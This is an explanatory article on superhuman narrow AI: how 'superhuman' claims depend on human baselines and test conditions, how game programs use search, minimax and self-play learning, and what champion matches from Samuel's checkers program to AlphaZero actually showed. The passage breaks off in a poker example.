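# Superhuman narrow AI: what counts as superhuman performance and why it does not imply generality

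## What "narrow", "general" and "superhuman" mean

Superhuman narrow AI is artificial intelligence that beats the best people at one bounded task and can do little or nothing outside it. The clearest case is in chess, where Stockfish, a free engine, takes a position and returns a move. Its developers wrote in the January 2026 release notes for Stockfish 18 that it is stronger than any human, even on old or low-end hardware. Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 more points on Elo, the rating system chess players use. The engine plays ordinary chess and Fischer Random, a variant with shuffled starting positions, but it cannot play draughts, add up a bill or explain one of its moves in words. If a user gives version 19 an invalid position or command, it prints an error message and shuts down.

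Strength at a task and range of tasks are separate properties. A *narrow system* is one built or trained for a single clearly bounded task or a small family of such tasks. *Generality* is the range of different tasks, including newly learned ones, on which a system reaches a given level of performance. A system's generality can therefore vary with the level chosen. It may cover a great many tasks at a beginner's level, fewer at a professional's and none at a champion's. The chess engine Stockfish, by contrast, covers about the same tiny range at every level.

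Generality also comes in degrees. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) divides it into six levels, from no ability to the full range of human cognitive tasks. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is at the first level above no ability, for systems that master one task but cannot transfer the skill even to closely related tasks. A Waymo self-driving car is one level higher because driving combines many related tasks.

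*Superhuman performance* means better results than the best humans on a stated task, by a stated measure, under stated conditions. Unlike "narrow", which describes a system, "superhuman" describes a result. A pocket calculator is superhuman at long division, but that isn't evidence of wider ability.

### Four choices behind a superhuman claim

People often use "superhuman" far more loosely, and *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) describes "super-human performance" as a vague term. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, makes a similar complaint about the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks", which doesn't specify the humans, the tasks, or how much access and effort each side gets. Even after the task is fixed, four choices remain: the humans to compare against, the test conditions, the performance measure, and the margin, including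 how certain it is.

The humans in the comparison can be average adults, experts, a champion or everyone alive. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least upper secondary schooling. Game programs have often played champions, but programs tested on language benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions, are mostly compared with a *human baseline*, the score that particular people got under particular conditions. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined the baselines for SuperGLUE, a popular set of ten language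 tasks. For six of the ten, the human score came from crowd workers, five of whom voted on each of 100 examples. A system that beats this score has outperformed those workers on those examples, which doesn't show that it would beat the best people at the task.

Labels such as "elite" need checking too. Heise's *Sony's table tennis robot beats top players* reports that Sony AI's study of its robot defined elite players as those with more than ten years of play and about 20 hours of training a week. The study grouped professionals separately, and the robot did much worse against them.

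Whether an AI model outperforms people can depend on the conditions under which the people were tested. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people questions about pictures, varying how long the picture stayed up and whether the question came first. Participants got 66.9% right when they saw the picture for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question. They got 81.0% right when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Of the 20 AI models they ran on the same items, 13 beat the lower human score and 6 beat the higher one. Even the higher score is not the best people could do, since participants could not zoom in on small details. Most published comparisons don't give readers enough information to judge these effects. Kang and colleagues audited 101 benchmark reports and found only one that stated a time limit for its human participants. Burnell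 and colleagues recommend giving people and machines the same instructions, answer format and tools.

The rules of a game supply a measure of performance by defining what counts as winning. For other tasks, researchers have to choose a measure, and often people supply the right answers as well. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) examines the problem this creates for tasks such as labelling images or judging the mood of a review. If researchers treat human labels as the truth, a model that judges better than the labellers is marked wrong every time it is right and they are wrong. A high score can also show less than it seems to. GPT-4, a 2023 language model from OpenAI, did well on the American bar exam. The exam is informative about human candidates because people who pass it tend to have other abilities that a lawyer needs. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* warns against assuming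 that a machine that does well also has those abilities.

A claim of superhuman performance also depends on the size of the margin and how certain it is. Winning 51 games out of 100 is almost no evidence that a program is better than its opponent. Statistical tests help, though matches against people tend to break their assumptions. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) calculated how likely it was that their program's win over a champion at the board game Stratego was luck. They noted that the calculation treats the games as independent, which they were not, since the champion could adapt from one game to the next. The best human score is also uncertain, since testing more people can raise it but not lower it. Burnell and colleagues note that the uncertainty around a sample's maximum is difficult to quantify.

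An invented example illustrates the four choices. A company announces that its program is superhuman at naming birds from their song. On 200 recordings, the program named 184 correctly, or 92%. Members of the public averaged 30%, ten professional ornithologists averaged 89%, and the best of the ten scored 93%. So the program beat the average adult and the average expert, but not the best expert. The ornithologists heard each clip once, through laptop speakers, and might have done better with headphones and a replay button. Every clip counted equally and most were of common garden birds, so a program that failed on every rare species could still have reached 92%. With only 200 clips, the 95% margin of error on the program's score is 1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / 200), or nearly four points either way, a range that includes both the experts' average and the best expert's score. The company can fairly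 say that its program did about as well as a good ornithologist at naming mostly common birds after one hearing, which isn't superhuman by the definition above.

### The Levels of AGI grid

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, is the best-known attempt to chart AI performance and generality together. Its table has six rows for levels of performance and two columns for narrow and general systems. The fourth level, originally called "Virtuoso", became "Exceptional" in a later revision.

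| Level | Threshold | Narrow examples | General examples (September 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | none | Calculator software | Human-in-the-loop computing, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Watson, Siri | Not yet achieved |
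| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | Not yet achieved |

Above the "Emerging" level, the percentiles are relative to adults who have the relevant skill, so a program's English prose is compared only with that of literate, fluent people. To be rated at a given level in the general column, a system must reach that level on most cognitive tasks, and it may do far better on a few.

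Morris and colleagues call the placings approximate. They put Deep Blue a level below Stockfish, even though Deep Blue beat the world chess champion. This is probably because a one-point win over one man in six games is weak evidence of outperforming all humans, whereas no human has a realistic chance against a modern engine. They put calculator software at Level 0, although it is better at arithmetic than anyone alive, because they do not count it as AI. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, is at the top level because they judge that it does this single task better than the world's leading scientists.

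The general column dates from September 2023. Its models are now several generations old, and it doesn't show where their successors belong. Morris and colleagues also didn't provide a test with the grid, leaving open which tasks make up generality and what share of them a system must pass. Burnell and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the grid, have since proposed measuring ten cognitive faculties, including memory, attention and social cognition. Each system would get a profile showing what percentage of a human sample it outperforms on each faculty.

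### How the programs work

Five technical ideas underlie most of the systems in the history of superhuman narrow AI. The oldest is *search*, which means choosing a move by working through possible continuations and comparing where they lead. The program considers each legal move, then each reply, then each answer to that reply. Chess offers roughly thirty moves at every turn, so looking four turns ahead gives about 30⁴, or 810,000, sequences of moves. Programs therefore skip branches that cannot affect the choice, and they rely on speed. Stockfish 18 can search more than 500 million positions a second on the fastest machines.

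Even at that speed, a search seldom reaches the end of the game, so the program needs a way to judge the positions where it stops. An *evaluation function* is a rule or neural network that estimates how good a position is without playing the game out. A crude one for chess adds up the values of the pieces, counting a rook as five pawns and a queen as nine. Search and evaluation can partly make up for each other, so a program that looks further ahead can use a rougher estimate.

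A *neural network* is a mathematical function made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve: output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where b is another adjustable number. Training usually starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps, over many examples, to reduce the error. No programmer writes the rule that the finished network follows. The network that controls Ace, the Sony table-tennis robot, has about 4.5 million weights, according to Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026).

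*Reinforcement learning* is training that makes actions more likely when they lead to higher reward. The reward is a number, and the designers decide what earns it. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program to play an online strategy game and based its reward solely on whether it won or lost. Sony's engineers gave their robot more detailed guidance by adding a reward for anticipating the ball's flight and moving early to where the robot would hit it.

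In *self-play*, a program trains by playing against copies of itself. Its opponent improves as it does, so the two stay well matched, and it needs no record of human games. But it must play a huge number of games, which requires a fast and accurate simulator of the real task. Sokota and colleagues wrote one for Stratego that runs millions of steps a second. They expect their methods to work for other strategic problems where such a simulator can be built. This is easy for board games but not for much of ordinary life.

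### Milestones, 1962 to 2026

The last column of the table matters most because the human comparison changes from row to row, from a single strong player in 1962 to one annotator in 2015 and the whole ranked population of an online game in 2019. Several of the results fall short of superhuman performance as defined above. The figures for the first Stratego entry come from *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), and those for the last three rows come from Sokota and colleagues, Straka and colleagues, and Sony AI.

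| Year | System | Task | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | Samuel's program | Checkers (draughts) | Won one game against Robert Nealey, a strong player |
| 1979 | BKG 9.8 | Backgammon | Beat world champion Luigi Villa 7–1 |
| 1994 | Chinook | Checkers | Drew six games with champion Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew through illness |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | Chess | Beat world champion Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ |
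| 2011 | Watson | *Jeopardy!* quiz show | Beat star champions Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter |
| 2015 | Microsoft's image networks | Labelling ImageNet photographs | Made fewer errors than one trained annotator |
| 2016 | AlphaGo | Go | Beat Lee Sedol, a many-time international champion, 4–1 |
| 2017 | Libratus | Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em | Beat four professionals over 120,000 hands |
| 2019 | OpenAI Five | *Dota 2*, with a restricted choice of characters | Beat the reigning world champion team 2–0 |
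| 2019 | AlphaStar | *StarCraft II* | Ranked above 99.8% of active players |
| 2020 | AlphaFold 2 | Predicting protein structure | Outscored every other research group in a blind contest |
| 2022 | DeepNash | Stratego | Ranked in the top three on an online platform, with an 84% win rate |
| 2023 | Swift | Drone racing | Won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots |
| 2025 | Ataraxos | Stratego | 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws against Pim Niemeijer, the game's most decorated player |
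| 2026 | Generals.io agent | *Generals.io*, an online strategy game | Beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18 |
| 2026 | Ace | Table tennis | Won at least one match against seven of eight professionals with current or past world rankings |

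## Champion matches won by search programs, 1962 to 1997

From the 1960s to the 1990s, the most publicised tests of game programs were matches against champions. A match produces a clear winner, but it is a small experiment with one human subject, few games and conditions that the two sides negotiate. Most of the programs combined search with game knowledge that their programmers had largely put in by hand.

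### How a search program chooses a move

A search program examines a tree of continuations, with the current position as the root and each move or reply as a branch. Where the search stops, the evaluation function scores each position, high if it favors the program and low if it favors the opponent.

The program then works back up the tree by *minimax*. If it is the program's turn in a position, that position is worth as much as its best continuation. If it is the opponent's turn, the position is worth only as much as the continuation that is worst for the program, since a good opponent would choose that one. With e(p) as the evaluation function, the value V(p) of a position p is:

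- e(p), if the search stops at p
- the highest V among the positions one move later, if the program is to move
- the lowest V among the positions one move later, if the opponent is to move

Suppose the program has three moves and the opponent has two replies to each.

| Program's move | Score after first reply | Score after second reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 2 | not examined | at most 2 |
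| C | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The program plays C. The 6 is the highest score in the table, but the opponent would avoid it by choosing the second reply.

Move B illustrates *alpha-beta pruning*, the shortcut that makes deep search practical. Once the first reply to B scores 2, B is worth at most 2, whatever the second reply leads to. Move A already guarantees 3, so the program drops B. Alpha is the score the program can already guarantee, here 3, and beta is the score the opponent can already hold it to, here 2. The program abandons a branch as soon as beta is no higher than alpha, and still finds a move as good as a full search would.

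With b moves in each position and an even search depth d, a full search evaluates bᵈ final positions, while alpha-beta needs only 2b^(d/2) − 1 if it examines the best moves first. For thirty moves per position and a depth of four, that is 1,799 positions instead of 810,000. No program orders its moves perfectly, but even a rough guess at the best move lets it search much deeper in the same time.

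Most of the human knowledge in these programs went into the evaluation function. In Chinook, a checkers program from the University of Alberta, this function was a weighted sum of about two dozen components. The team tried several ways of setting the weights automatically, but none did as well as tuning them by hand.

### Samuel's program and the game against Nealey

Arthur Samuel of IBM began work on a checkers program in the 1950s. It searched ahead, evaluated positions and learned from experience. According to IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve*, the program recorded the positions it reached and whether they led to a win, and it played thousands of games against itself.

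In 1962 Arthur Samuel's checkers program won a game against Robert Nealey, a blind player from Stamford, Connecticut. IBM's *Research News* billed him as a former state champion and one of the country's foremost players. But the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, which reprints an account by Chinook's creator, Jonathan Schaeffer, says that Nealey didn't win the Connecticut title until 1966, that he did not play in the premier events, and that his reputation apparently came from beating local players.

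Both sides played poorly. According to Chinook's later analysis, the game was a draw until Nealey's 16th move, when he moved the last piece guarding his back row and gave the program a king. Nine moves later Samuel's program blundered too, with a move that Samuel praised in his own notes as a masterstroke. Nealey could then have drawn but missed the chance.

Nealey won a rematch by post the following year, with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program played four games each against Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, the two contestants for the world championship, and lost all eight. Including the 1962 game, its record over 15 games was one win, five draws and nine losses. The 1962 game showed that a program could beat a decent player who was playing below his usual standard, which was still impressive for the time.

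The publicity outlasted the later results. Magazines in the 1970s described computers as unbeatable at checkers. In 1992, Schaeffer asked an official of Canada's main science funding agency why it had turned down his checkers project, and the official asked whether Samuel hadn't solved the game thirty years before. IBM now calls Nealey a "self-described" master, but IEEE Computer Society's *Arthur Lee Samuel* still credits Samuel's program with championship-level play.

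### BKG 9.8 and the luck of the dice

Backgammon is poorly suited to search. Two dice can fall in 21 ways, and a player can usually play each throw in about 20 ways, so every extra turn multiplies the number of positions by roughly 400. *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion* (Berliner, 1980) describes Berliner's program BKG 9.8, which used almost no search. It considered its legal plays for the current throw and used nearly all its computation to evaluate the resulting positions.

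This made the quality of the evaluation function critical, and Hans Berliner, of Carnegie Mellon University, had noticed that abrupt rules cause strange play. His example comes from chess, where a king should hide in a corner during the middle game and come out in the endgame. Suppose a program switches from one rule to the other when a certain number of pieces have left the board. If its king is badly placed for the endgame, it will go to great lengths to avoid the next exchange, even when avoiding it makes the position worse. Berliner's remedy was an evaluation of the form

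V = A₁F₁ + A₂F₂ + … + AₙFₙ

where each F scores some feature of the position, such as how well a player's pieces block the opponent's. Each A is a weight that depends on the context, such as the stage of the game, and changes only gradually. An earlier version without this method had solved 45% of the problems it attempted in an intermediate textbook, while a version with it solved 66% of the full set.

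On July 15, 1979, in Monte Carlo, the backgammon program BKG 9.8 beat Luigi Villa, who had just become world champion, 7–1 in an exhibition match to 7 points. The program won four of the five games, and these brought it seven points because players can double the stakes during a game.

Berliner reported that his program had somewhat better dice than Villa, and his analysis confirmed that Villa was the better player. When he gave the program the 80 positions in which Villa had a real choice, it picked Villa's move 51 times. In the other 29 it found one clearly better move and seven clearly worse ones, and Berliner didn't think he was a strong enough player to judge the rest. The program also made two potentially serious mistakes in the match, but a lucky turn at the end of the third game saved it.

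A match to 7 points is also too short to settle much. Berliner estimated that a good intermediate player would have about a one-in-three chance of winning one against a world-class opponent, while an equal would have a one-in-two chance. Ignoring the margin of victory, the win should therefore raise the odds that BKG was Villa's equal, rather than a good intermediate player, by a factor of only 1.5. Villa also may not have taken the match seriously at first, because his opponent's moves came from a remote-controlled robot that rolled about and bumped into things, though the match had a winner-take-all purse of $5,000.

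Still, the program played well. Berliner (1980) recounts in *Computer Backgammon* that in the final game it made a move that surprised even its programmers and drew applause from the experts in the room. The match showed that a program could play backgammon at a respectable level with hardly any search, but not that it was better than the champion. Berliner thought that he himself was still slightly better than the program.

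### Chinook against Marion Tinsley

Marion Tinsley was a much stronger opponent. According to Schaeffer's *Marion Tinsley* (1996), Tinsley lost seven of the thousands of games he played in the last 45 years of his life, two of them to Chinook. The checkers federations would not let a computer compete for the human world title, so Tinsley resigned it to play Chinook.

Chinook combined alpha-beta search with an evaluation function, an opening book (a stored collection of good first moves) and endgame databases. The databases listed billions of positions with few pieces left, each with its exact result under perfect play. When the search reached one of these positions, the program could look up the result instead of estimating it.

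Tinsley could judge some positions better than a deep search could. In a 1990 exhibition game, Chinook searched 20 moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, and rated its own position as better. As Schaeffer played Chinook's move, Tinsley told him he would regret it. Chinook lost, and it would have had to search about 60 moves ahead to find the reason.

Tinsley and Chinook met in London in August 1992 for a match of up to 40 games. Tinsley won four, Chinook won two and 33 were draws. Hartston, in *The doctor brings Chinook down to earth*, reports a final score of 20½–18½, with the last game unplayed because it could not change the result. The match's length makes it better evidence than a single game or a short exhibition, but Schaeffer's game-by-game account in *Man Versus Machine* shows how much the score depended on things other than checkers.

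Chinook was one game ahead when it stopped producing moves in game 18. The organisers and Tinsley agreed to let it continue on a backup machine, but Schaeffer's team decided that sportsmanship required them to resign. Published analysis gives the position as a draw. If the game had ended that way, the players would have been level after 38 games, although they might have played the later games differently. Chinook was lucky too, because Tinsley had overlooked a win in game 7. A fault in the audience's display crashed Chinook during game 11, and the sides agreed to draw that game and the next.

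The program also changed during the match. It twice misjudged the danger to pieces that an enemy king could attack from behind, so the team added a rule about such pieces before game 13. Over the second weekend they fixed an error that had made the search up to three times slower in some positions. Before game 29 they altered the search and steered the program away from published lines, and later they made it less likely to exchange pieces. Schaeffer regards the program that played from game 29 onwards as a different one. The match score therefore measures the combined performance of the team and a series of programs.

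Game 25 exposed a weakness in minimax. Chinook was in trouble and gave away a piece because its search had found a long line in which Tinsley would win anyway. Another move would have made Tinsley show that he had found that line too. Minimax assumes that the opponent will see everything the program sees, so it doesn't favor moves that a fallible opponent might answer wrongly. This assumption did little harm against Tinsley, but it would waste chances against a weaker player.

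For the August 1994 rematch, Chinook had faster hardware, a much larger opening book and databases covering 148 billion positions. The first six games were draws. Tinsley then withdrew because of his health and gave up the title, so Chinook became world man-machine champion without winning a game in the match. Doctors diagnosed Tinsley with cancer a week later, and he died in April 1995, having never lost a match to Chinook.

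Chinook defended its title in two further matches. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) places it close to the best player's level by 1994. That seems right, because six draws cannot show which side was stronger, particularly in a game that Schaeffer's team later proved to be a draw with perfect play.

### Deep Blue against Garry Kasparov

IBM's chess machine Deep Blue first played world champion Garry Kasparov in Philadelphia in February 1996. It won the opening game, but Kasparov took the six-game match 4–2. IBM then revised the machine, which won a six-game rematch in New York in May 1997 by 3½–2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws.

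Deep Blue's 1997 win over Kasparov is weak evidence that it was the stronger player. Only three games in the match were decisive, and either of two equally good players would have a 50% chance of winning at least two of them. Kasparov scored 6½–5½ over his two matches against Deep Blue, although the machine was weaker in the first. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) also cautions that the win doesn't imply that Deep Blue was better overall. It gives 2006 as the year the top chess program's rating passed the top human's.

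Kasparov did not play his best against Deep Blue in 1997. He resigned the second game in a position that analysts soon afterwards judged he could have drawn, and he lost the last game quickly after going wrong in the opening. IBM's team had grandmasters and Kasparov's published games to help it prepare, while he had almost no information about the machine. The rules also let the team modify the program between games. IBM declined a rematch, so nobody found out how Kasparov would have done once he knew his opponent. The match still showed, for the first time, that a machine could beat the world's best player over six games at normal tournament speed.

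Deep Blue reached champion level mainly through speed. Hsu writes in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999) that one of his original goals was to see what would happen if a strong chess machine became about a thousand times faster. The 1997 machine had 480 custom chips, each of which could generate chess moves, evaluate positions and control part of the search. The first version of the chip took more than three years to design, and very little of the design was usable outside chess.

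| Part of Deep Blue | What it contained | Use outside chess |
|---|---|---|
| Custom chips | Circuits for generating chess moves, evaluating positions and searching | None without a new design |
| Evaluation function | About 8,000 chess patterns, covering such things as king safety and passed pawns | None |
| Opening book | First moves that grandmasters had selected and checked | None |
| Endgame tables | Exact results for positions with five or fewer pieces, and some with six | None for the tables, but the method of building them works for other games |
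| Search method | Alpha-beta, with the work split among many processors | Other two-player games with known rules and nothing hidden |
| Host computer | A commercial IBM supercomputer | Almost any large computation |

Only the parts of a chess program that contained no chess knowledge could be reused elsewhere. A programmer could adapt the search method to checkers by writing a new move generator and evaluation function, and Chinook's search was closely related to those in chess programs. But Deep Blue's move generator and evaluation function were built into its chips. Even the search method works only for tasks in which the program knows every legal move and its exact effect, which rules out most of what people do at work.

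### Logistello against Takeshi Murakami

Three months after Deep Blue's win, an Othello program running on an ordinary PC beat the reigning world champion by a much wider margin. Othello players place discs on an 8×8 board and turn over any of the opponent's discs trapped in a line between two of their own. The program, Michael Buro's Logistello, played Takeshi Murakami in Princeton from August 4 to 7, 1997, and won all six games.

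*Frequently asked questions about the match*, a web page from before the event, compares the chess machine Deep Blue with the Othello program Logistello. Deep Blue examined more than 200 million positions a second and Logistello about 160,000, yet both looked at least 13 moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately. Othello is easier than chess for a computer because a typical position has about 10 legal moves rather than 35, but it is harder for people because one move can flip discs all over the board, making the next position difficult to picture.

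The match conditions gave Murakami little excuse for losing to Logistello, and he made no excuses. Under *Match Rules*, each side had two hours per game and the players alternated colours. Buro had published his methods, and hundreds of Logistello's games were available to study. Murakami writes in *Othello* (2000) that he analysed some of these games beforehand and hoped to win at least one game in the match. His best result was a 27–37 loss, and he lost the fourth game 9–55. *Othello man machine match* (Althoefer, 1997) gives the first three scores as 48–16, 48–16 and 38–26 to Logistello.

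Logistello was most dominant near the end of a game. With 24 squares still empty, it could work out the result of perfect play within about six minutes, whereas Murakami writes that even world-class players can make mistakes with five squares left. He thought Kasparov would have beaten Deep Blue under better conditions, but that he himself would have lost to Logistello even if he had been ten times stronger.

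This is the only match here whose result by itself makes a good case for superhuman performance, although six games against one person is a small sample. If the players were equal, a given side would win 6–0 only once in 64 matches, ignoring draws, and most of these games were not close. Murakami wasn't in decline either, since he won the world championship again in 1998.

Logistello also relied less on human judgement. *LOGISTELLO* (Buro, 2002) lists the patterns the program used to evaluate positions, including full rows, diagonals and corner regions. A row of eight squares, each black, white or empty, has 3⁸ = 6,561 possible arrangements, and the program stored a value for each one at each stage of the game. To evaluate a position, it added the values of the patterns on the board. There were too many values for a person to set sensibly, so Buro fitted them to about 17 million training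 positions by regression, a statistical method that chooses the values whose sums best match known results.

In *Improving Heuristic Mini-Max Search by Supervised Learning*, Buro presents the fitting method as a way to make it much easier for programmers to find and weight useful features. The method could work for other games, but a programmer would have to supply new building blocks for the patterns and millions of new positions. The finished tables were useful only for Othello.

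## Champion matches won by programs that learn from self-play

Logistello's pattern values came from data, but Buro still chose the kinds of pattern. A neural network trained by self-play can find useful patterns itself. Tesauro tested this approach on backgammon in the early 1990s, and from 2016 onward, programs that extended it beat champions at games where older methods had failed.

### TD-Gammon's training

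Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that uses a network to estimate the expected result of a position. Like BKG 9.8, it picks the play that leads to the best-rated position. It started with random weights and trained by playing against itself, so its first games lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in normal play.

A game's result arrives only at the end, which makes it hard to tell which moves deserve the credit. TD-Gammon uses *temporal-difference learning*, which treats each new estimate as a correction to earlier ones. Suppose the network gives White a 60% chance of winning, then 50% one move later. Training lowers the earlier estimate towards the later one. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate. In the notation of Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, the change in the weights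 w is

wₜ₊₁ − wₜ = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) (∇Yₜ + λ∇Yₜ₋₁ + λ²∇Yₜ₋₂ + …)

Here Yₜ is the estimate at step t, and ∇Yₜ is the change in the weights that would raise that estimate fastest. The small number α sets the size of each correction, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far back the correction reaches. With λ = 0.5, the latest position gets the full correction, the one before it gets half, and the one before that gets a quarter.

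A network given only the positions of the pieces learned basic tactics within a few thousand games. After 200,000 games it matched Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games. Tesauro then created TD-Gammon 1.0 by giving the network Neurogammon's hand-made features as extra inputs, so the new program's strength came partly from human knowledge.

TD-Gammon came close to the best players but did not beat them over a series. Tesauro reports that successive versions lost by 13 points over 51 games, by 7 over 38 and by 1 over 40. The encyclopedia article *TD-Gammon* says the program lost a 100-game series to the world champion by 8 points in 1998. Kit Woolsey, then one of the world's top players, thought the program judged complex positions far better than he did, but that he was better at some technical endings. Experts also changed how they played several opening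 rolls because of its analysis. TD-Gammon was probably superhuman at judging complex positions before it was superhuman at the whole game.

Dice made self-play easier because they forced the program into varied positions. Without dice, a program can settle into a poor strategy that works only against itself. Tesauro expected chess and Go to need an artificial source of variety, and he thought their positions would be harder to evaluate.

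### AlphaGo's networks and search

Go offers about 250 legal moves per turn, and nobody had written a good evaluation function for it. DeepMind's AlphaGo used neural networks both to suggest moves and to judge positions. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe three stages of training:

1. A *policy network*, which gives each legal move a probability, learned to imitate strong human players from 30 million positions. It predicted 57% of expert moves in games it had not seen.
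2. A copy of this network improved by playing against its own earlier versions. It won more than 80% of its games against the original.
3. A *value network* learned to predict the winner from 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game. When the team had used many positions from the same human games, the network had memorised results instead of learning to judge positions.

AlphaGo combined the networks through *Monte Carlo tree search*, which spends most of its effort on promising moves instead of examining all moves to a similar depth. The program runs many simulations from the current position. At each step it follows the move with the highest

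Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, P is the policy network's probability for it, and N is the number of earlier visits. The bonus u steers the search toward plausible moves that it has rarely visited. Suppose move A has Q = 0.50, P = 0.6 and five visits, while move B has Q = 0.48, P = 0.3 and one visit. With a constant of 1, A scores 0.50 + 0.6/6 = 0.60 and B scores 0.48 + 0.3/2 = 0.63, so the next simulation follows B.

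When a simulation reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick playout to the end of the game. It then updated the average value and visit count of every move on the path to that position. After the last simulation, it played the most visited move.

The policy network from the first stage guided this search better than the stronger self-play version did, presumably because human experts consider a wider range of good moves. AlphaGo therefore still relied on human games when it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in 2015.

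### AlphaGo against Lee Sedol and Ke Jie

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016, losing the fourth game. Five games is a small sample, and if the two had been equally strong, AlphaGo would still have had a 19% chance of winning at least four.

In May 2017 a later version of AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, 3–0 in Wuzhen, China. According to Okun, who reported from the event, DeepMind said this version had trained entirely on its predecessors' self-play games. It won the first game by half a point, the smallest possible margin in Go (Sixth Tone, *Ke Jie, Humanity’s Last Hope, Loses to AlphaGo by Half a Point*, 2017). But AlphaGo's training rewarded winning regardless of margin, so the half-point result doesn't mean the game was close.

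An equal player would win all three games of a match 12.5% of the time, so AlphaGo's 3–0 win is more convincing alongside its online results. A few months earlier, it had won 60 fast online games against leading players without a loss. *AlphaGo's next move* (Hassabis and Silver, 2017) then announced the program's retirement from match play. No champion got a long series in which to look for AlphaGo's weaknesses, and researchers later found serious weaknesses in other Go programs.

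### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, uses no human games. It starts with random weights and the rules. A single network produces both the move probabilities p and an estimate v of the result, and training repeats a loop:

1. The program plays itself, running a Monte Carlo tree search before every move. The network's probabilities guide the search.
2. It records the share of visits that each move received, π, and the final result, z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
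3. Training adjusts the weights so that p moves towards π and v moves towards z.
4. The updated network guides the next games.

Search improves the network because π is usually a better guide to good moves than p was. If the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search spends 60% of its visits on it after looking ahead, training raises the 10% towards 60%. The next search considers that move sooner and can look further beyond it. Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, write the error that training reduces as

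l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network's prediction is far from the actual result. The second, summed over the legal moves, is large when the network assigns low probability to moves that ranked highly in the search. The third discourages large weights, θ.

The finished program played other programs, with three hours per side for each game and 15 more seconds per move.

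| Game | Training time | Opponent | AlphaZero's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 9 hours | Stockfish, 2016 version | 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws |
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | about 12 hours | Elmo, 2017 version | won 91.2% of games |
| Go | about 13 days | AlphaGo Zero, its predecessor | won 61% of games |

The short training times depended on 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips, which generated the self-play games. AlphaZero searched about 60,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, so its network compensated for a search that was a thousand times slower. In Go, AlphaZero played a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for the same number of steps, not the strongest version.

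The chess match also replaced a less convincing test. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) had reported 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against Stockfish at exactly one minute per move, which stopped Stockfish from saving time for difficult positions. The later match let Stockfish manage its own time, and AlphaZero still won clearly.

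The evidence that AlphaZero was superhuman is indirect, because it beat programs that were already stronger than the best people rather than beating people themselves. This evidence is persuasive in chess, where the gap between engines and people was large. Stockfish has since adopted a neural network, so the 2018 result no longer shows which approach is stronger.

The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a method could be both general and strong. "General" describes the learning method, which worked on three board games with almost the same settings. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network could not play Go. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), said that systems with very strong specific skills often failed on slightly modified tasks.

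### Why hidden information breaks the method

AlphaZero's search works because both players can see the whole board. Each position then has a definite value under perfect play, however the players reached it. In poker, the value of a bet also depends on what the player would have done with different cards.

Suppose a pot holds $100 and a player bets another $100, holding either the best hand or a worthless one. The opponent can pay $100 to call, and wins $200 if the bet is a bluff. If a share q of such bets are bluffs, calling earns on average

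200q − 100(1 − q) = 300q − 100

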